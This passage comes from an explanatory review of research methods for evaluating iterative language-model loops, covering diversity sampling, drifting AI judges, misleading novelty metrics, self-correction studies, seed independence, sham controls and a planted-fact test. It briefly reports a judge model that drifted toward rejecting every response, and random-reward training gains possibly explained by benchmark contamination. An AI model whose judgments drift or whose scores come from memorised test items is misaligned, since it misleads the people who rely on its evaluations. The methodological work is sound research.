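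The researchers compared this with raising the temperature of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, counting only responses of nearly normal quality or better so that nonsense couldn't raise it.

| Source of variation | Diversity of chat answers | Diversity of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| T = 3, limited to the 20 most probable tokens | 3.5 | 0.4 |
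| T = 5, limited to the 20 most probable tokens | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Random choice between listed ideas | 10.1 | 9.4 |

Choosing randomly between ideas made the stories more varied and kept them readable, whereas very high temperatures ruined them. The method needed external random numbers. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, diversity in chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because it tended to pick options near the middle. The method also worked with greedy decoding, and it produced more diverse output as models got better at following instructions.

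Still, the options come from the model, and ten decisions with eight options each allow about a billion plans. A loop also needs a test to find out which of them work.

In a pilot study on protein design, Geng, Zhang and colleagues added an outside check. GPT-5.5 described proteins that might bind to each of eight targets, and a fixed model turned the descriptions into structures. A separate folding model then predicted how each protein would fit its target, and the researchers kept the designs that scored above a threshold. Of these, the designs from the dice method had the most varied structures. For one target in cancer treatment, the dice method found designs with a mixture of structural elements, while two other prompting methods found only designs made of helices. The folding model's scores are predictions, so only a laboratory test could show whether the proteins bind.

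### A judge that changes with the model

Many tasks have no proof checker or laboratory test, so developers use another AI model as the judge. Li and colleagues retrained such a judge on its own output. The judge decided whether a chatbot's responses met a user's requirements, such as keeping replies concise. In one version, it had to infer the requirements from the conversation, without a correct list to compare them with. Each new round of training used the judge's earlier verdicts.

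The judge accepted fewer responses in every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, even though the researchers used the same responses throughout. The criticisms looked plausible in each round, so someone reading a single round might not have noticed the drift. Li and colleagues don't give acceptance rates, but small changes can compound quickly. If each round halved the odds of acceptance, a judge that began by accepting 80% of responses would accept only 0.4% after ten rounds.

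A judge that rejects everything is useless for selection because its verdicts convey no information. In reinforcement learning, it gives every output the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. A judge that drifts toward accepting everything is no better, since the loop then trains on unfiltered output. Generating more candidates or raising the temperature can't fix either problem.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend a judge that stays fixed while the model changes. They cite a system from Anthropic in which one agent proposes solutions and a separate, unchanging evaluator judges them. The system did much better than a single agent that did both jobs. They see this as confirmation of their theory, but the separate judge may have helped for other reasons, such as having different instructions.

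A fixed judge can still be unreliable. *Jagged Judges* (2026) added 64 random characters to a judge's instructions and told it to ignore them. Even with greedy decoding, the judge's output then varied about as much as it would at a temperature of 0.5. Only the random characters differ in this test, so the answer under review can't be the cause of a changed verdict.

Random errors of this kind tend to average out. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. A consistent bias doesn't average out, and drawing more candidates makes it more harmful. If one output in 1,000 is wrong in a way the judge never catches, ten draws have a 1% chance of including one. With 1,000 draws, the chance is 63%, the same as the chance of finding an equally rare right answer.

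## How measurements mistake variation for new information

When a loop has no proof checker or reliable judge, researchers often assess it by how much its text changes. The common measures compare each output with earlier outputs, or one run with another. None of them checks the output against the world, so all of them can rise when the loop has gained no new information.

### Five measures of change

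Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931." Changing the year to 1932 in the next draft alters one character out of 26, for an edit distance of 0.04 when divided by the length of the longer sentence. The score is 0.48 if the next draft instead says "The bridge was officially opened in the year 1931." Edit distance therefore scores padding much higher than a change of fact. A higher temperature raises the score by producing more rewording, and random letters would score higher still.

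A second measure is the share of three-word sequences that haven't appeared in any earlier draft. Replacing one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence makes three of its eight sequences new. A program that picks words at random from a list of 10,000 can produce a trillion different sequences, so almost everything it writes will count as new for as long as it runs.

New word sequences are also a poor guide to good writing. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers rate expressions in fiction by people and models, collecting 8,618 ratings. They also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in text collections used to train language models. Writers were more likely to call an expression creative, meaning original, sensible and fitting in context, when its wording was rarer, but about 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter were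 still negative. In text from two open models, rarer expressions also fitted their context less well, which was not true of human writing.

Character entropy applies Shannon's formula to how often each letter or symbol occurs. Changing 1931 to 1913 doesn't affect it, and neither does reversing the whole text. With 26 letters and a space, the maximum is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character, which text reaches only if all 27 characters are equally common, as they would roughly be in random typing.

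Random wording also affects the distance between successive embeddings, although this measure seems closer to meaning. Suppose a draft's meaning never changes and accounts for four fifths of its embedding's squared length, while the other fifth comes from wording that changes at random in every round. Successive drafts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the measured distance stays at about 0.2 per round. In Hintze and colleagues' picture loops, temperature likewise affected the size of each step much more than the total distance traveled.

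The last measure is the spread between separate runs. The model that favored 1931 over 1932 by 4 to 1 gives different years in 32% of pairs of runs at T = 1 and in 44% at T = 2, although its answers are less informative at T = 2. Nonsense can also increase the spread. Of the interventions Kong and colleagues tried, only training that rewarded diversity significantly increased the distance between runs, and it did so because each run degenerated into its own repetitive text.

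Researchers have sometimes built this confusion into their choice of measures. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023) treated temperature as a sign of a text's "true diversity" and preferred measures that predicted temperature well, which selects for sensitivity to randomness. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested temperature and content separately. On sets of responses chosen to have similar variety of wording, measures based on word sequences could hardly distinguish varied content from uniform content. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that one measure followed temperature closely and didn't seem to reflect quality.

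### A verification step in a self-correction loop

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) used four of these measures to study whether models can correct themselves without outside help. DeVilling ran three small commercial models on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks at a temperature of 0.7, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In every round, the model received its previous output with an instruction to improve it. Half of the sequences also included one verification step in round 3, such as a calculation, a factual lookup or a code run.

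Without the verification step, the average edit distance between successive outputs fell from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. In the sequences with the step, it rose 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4. DeVilling calls edit distance a measure of "informational change" and concludes that contact with something outside the text restored the flow of information.

The verification step may have added new information, but edit distance can't establish that it did. The step also gave the model new text and changed its instruction. Either change could have led to more rewriting, and no sequence received irrelevant or false text for comparison. The figure for round 4 also appears to compare the output written during verification with the next one, written after the normal instruction returned. That switch alone could increase the edit distance. DeVilling warns that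 a lookup can merely rephrase what the model already wrote, and that a test can be too easy to fail. Such a step would add no information but could still raise the edit distance.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a loop's text can change without new facts. Models revised texts up to eight times to meet requirements such as an exact word count, and after each attempt a program listed every remaining mistake. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly. In runs that had started repeating, the researchers deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the current draft and the list of its mistakes.

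| | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in next drafts that were not repeats | 42 points | 49 points |
| Increase in runs that eventually succeeded | 11 points | 5 points |
| Runs that eventually succeeded after the deletion | 22% | 8% |

Deleting the history would look like a large increase in novelty by the measures above, but most of the runs still failed. With other models and tasks, deleting it sometimes made repetition much more common.

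Accuracy is a better measure because it depends on whether the answer is right. In DeVilling's arithmetic and code tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly in the sequences without verification, even as the models kept rewording their answers. This is evidence that a change in text need not be progress. But the paper gives accuracy only for those sequences, so we can't tell whether the verification step made answers more accurate.

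Level accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026) describes this with two rates. Suppose a share a of the answers is right, and in each round the model fixes a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share e of its right ones. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a) c > a e

Self-correction raises the accuracy of a model that is 80% accurate only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy stays the same. In tests of seven models, o3-mini gained 3.4 points from self-correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Accuracy can therefore change without outside feedback, which makes a direct comparison with and without verification even more necessary.

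*The Mirror Loop* is a small study by one author, with six sequences for each combination of model, task type and condition, all run at the same temperature. The decline in rewriting is reasonably credible because it appeared in all three models and fits what Wu and colleagues found when GPT-5.5 repeatedly improved abstracts. The 28% rise is much weaker evidence because it shows only that interrupting the loop changed its text. Character entropy doesn't support the conclusion either. The abstract lists it among the measures that agreed, but it stayed nearly flat, as it would in almost any ordinary English text. The code and data are public, and in a LessWrong post about the study, DeVilling invites readers to propose a better measure of informational change.

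### Repeated seeds are not independent witnesses

Running the same loop many times with different seeds can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose we ask the bridge model for the year 1,000 times, and 800 of the answers are 1931. If these were 1,000 independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, the odds in favor of 1931 would be 4⁶⁰⁰ to 1. But all the answers come from one set of weights, so even if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the odds are still 4 to 1. The extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the probability the model assigns to 1931.

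*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists about the same mistake: counting one model's repeated answers as separate participants, which inflates the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting independent units instead, such as distinct prompt conditions. Using several models helps less than it might seem to. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models aren't fully independent of one another, partly because some derive from older ones.

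The same problem arises when the question is how loops behave in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the researchers could have chosen other questions. For a study with Q starting texts and K seeds for each, this gives

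variance of the average = data variance / Q + prediction variance / (Q × K)

More seeds reduce only the second term. To take invented numbers, suppose the data variance is 0.04 and the prediction variance is 0.12:

| Starting texts | Seeds for each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

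Treating the first 1,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points. Running 19,000 more from the same starting texts would hardly reduce the actual error, but spreading the original 1,000 over more starting texts would halve it.

Repeated seeds are still useful. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging over seeds can make such comparisons much more sensitive. Repeated runs also show how large a difference chance can produce. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) retests unchanged models with three seeds on 30 mathematics problems. It finds standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points and therefore treats differences of a point or less as noise. To measure the effect of chance on training, *Signal and Noise* (2025) trains several models that differ only in their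 seeds and calculates the standard deviation of their final scores.

Researchers also need to check that the seeds changed something that matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a judge model given the same prompt repeatedly wrote different text but reached the same verdict in all four tests.

### Stopping too soon

Another error is to conclude that a loop keeps producing new material because it hasn't repeated itself yet. Imagine a paragraph of 20 sentences, each with two possible wordings, and a loop that picks a wording for each sentence at random in every round. There are 1,048,576 versions of the paragraph, all with the same meaning. The chance that 500 rounds contain no exact repeat is about

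exp(−500² / (2 × 1,048,576)) = 0.89

On average, the first repeat would come after about 1,280 rounds. A researcher who stopped at 500 would usually report 500 different paragraphs.

To measure how soon repetition begins, Geng and colleagues recorded the first round in which a text matched any earlier one. If there was no match in T rounds, they recorded T + 1, which is sensible but only a lower limit. Suppose half of a set of runs first repeat at round 10 and the other half at round 1,000. An experiment that stops at round 50 would give an average of 30.5, although the true average is 505. It is safer to report the share of runs that have not repeated by each round, and to run some of them much longer.

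Jiang and colleagues extended 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions. By revision 32, 12 had succeeded, 113 were still failing, and 19 had run out of room for text. Ten of the 12 successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, which accounted for 24 of the extended runs. Eight revisions were therefore far too few to judge that model, but more revisions made little difference to most of the others.

*The Mirror Loop* stopped each sequence after ten rounds. DeVilling counted a sequence as having leveled off when its edit distance averaged less than 0.05 over three rounds. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o mini sequences without verification met that threshold, and only 4 met a stricter one of 0.02. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the other sequences would have ended up.

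### Sham inputs

Medical researchers compare a drug with a dummy pill because taking any pill can affect a patient. A loop experiment needs a sham input for the same reason. The researchers could save a loop's draft after a few rounds and continue it in four ways:

- One copy receives real outside facts that bear on the task.
- Another receives irrelevant or false text with the same instruction, length and surprise, where surprise is log₂ (1/p) for a passage to which the model gives probability p.
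- A third receives no new text, but its random number generator restarts from a new seed.
- The last copy continues untouched.

The third and fourth copies show how much two drafts differ by chance. Any further change in the second copy is a response to being given new text, whatever it says. Only the first copy's improvement over the second, preferably in accuracy, can be credited to the real facts. The model may ignore an irrelevant passage too easily, so a false passage on the same subject is often a better sham.

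The closest match is a program-repair experiment in İşcan (2026), *Falsification, Not Exposure*. It used 290 pairs, each consisting of a programming problem and a small model whose eight earlier attempts at it had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a program counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests.

| What the model received besides the problem | Successes out of 290 |
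|---|---|
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same format | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |
| The failed tests alone | 15 |
| Nothing | 26 |

The generic advice served as sham feedback. It had as many bullet points as the real test results, and the prompts averaged almost the same length, at 1,476 and 1,483 characters. The real results led to 15 more successes than the sham, so their content seems to have helped. But models that started again from scratch did just as well as those given the real results. Seeing their own failed program apparently held the models back, and the test results made up for it. Without the restart condition, one could easily have concluded that the feedback had a net benefit.

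This result calls for caution because İşcan didn't match the two kinds of text on exact token count or surprise, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment also illustrates the limits of new seeds. It was partly a rerun of an earlier experiment, using the same 290 pairs with fresh seeds. Both times, starting again and the failed program with test results each had 18 more successes than the failed program alone. İşcan avoids calling this an independent replication. In a separate sample of 60 new pairs, the comparison between the real results and the sham reversed.

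*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 mathematics problems by 29.1 points, while training it with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points. Without the random condition, someone might have attributed the whole 29.1 points to information in the rewards.

The gains from random rewards didn't carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. One explanation is that the model that improved had seen many of the older problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers think the training procedure amplified useful habits the model already had, or that stronger models benefit more. The question remains open. *Probe with Participation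 Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on identical outputs with identical random rewards. They responded differently, so the cause must be a difference between the models.

### Recording where inputs come from

The opposite mistake is to credit a loop with something that came from outside it. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs that people were behind the posts. The agents' software normally woke them at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

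Timing is indirect evidence, because technical problems could also make an agent post irregularly. Li did find that the irregular agents returned first after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. But features of the posts' content, such as promotional language, were unrelated to timing. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of Moltbook, made no claims about where posts came from because the site's account checks were imperfect.

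Keeping a log during the experiment avoids having to reconstruct this afterwards. İşcan stored the seed for each of 7,000 generated programs and checked automatically that none had come from the earlier experiment. For a loop, the log should also include every prompt and its source, every document looked up and every choice a person made between outputs. This log shows where information could have entered the loop, but not whether any of it reached the final text.

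### A planted-fact test

The definition of mutual information suggests a direct test of that. Researchers can give a loop a fact it had no other way to obtain, then try to recover the fact from its output.

Suppose a loop is writing a guide to an invented harbor with eight piers. For each run, the researchers roll an eight-sided die outside the loop to choose the pier, X, that the ferry leaves from. All piers are equally likely, so X has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the real-fact arm, the loop receives a short passage naming the correct pier. After 20 rounds, a separate reader sees only the final guide and guesses the pier.

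If the reader is right with probability q, and wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other seven piers, the guess carries

I(X; guess) = 3 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ ((1 − q) / 7)

bits about X. This is 3 when the reader is always right and 0 when q is 1/8, the rate for blind guessing. By the data processing inequality, the guide contains at least as much information about X as the guess does.

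For the sham arm, the researchers roll the die a second time and give the loop a passage naming the pier from that roll. The passage is still about the ferry, but it is false in seven runs out of eight. Loops in both arms receive each of the eight passages equally often. Every measure computed from the text alone, including edit distance, new word sequences and embedding distance, must therefore be the same in both arms when averaged over many runs. The arms differ only in how their output relates to the first roll.

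The following results are invented to show how the test would work. Edit distance is for the round after the passage arrives.

| Arm | Edit distance | Guesses that match X | Information about X (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pier, T = 0.7 | 0.19 | 90% | 2.25 |
| Correct pier, T = 1.5 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pier from the second roll, T = 0.7 | 0.19 | 12.5% | 0 |
| New seed only, T = 0.7 | 0.12 | 12.5% | 0 |
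| Untouched, T = 0.7 | 0.12 | 12.5% | 0 |

In this example, raising the temperature nearly doubles the edit distance and destroys most of the planted information. The last three rows would be zero whatever numbers we invented, because nothing that enters those loops depends on X. Their output therefore can't depend on X either, at any temperature or with any seed.

The test needs enough runs. If the researchers calculated mutual information from a table of all eight piers against all eight guesses, chance patterns alone would add roughly half a bit with 80 runs and less than 0.05 bits with 800. They can estimate this error by shuffling the record of die rolls and repeating the calculation. Each run also needs its own roll, because 800 seeds with the same planted pier would test only one passage.

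Recovering a fact doesn't prove that the loop used it, since a model could copy the sentence from draft to draft. A harder version would give each pier its own timetable and ask for a journey plan, so the model would have to combine the planted fact with the timetable to get the right departure time. The test also can't detect gains from computation. A loop that proved a theorem but lost the planted fact would score zero, and verifying the theorem would require a proof checker.
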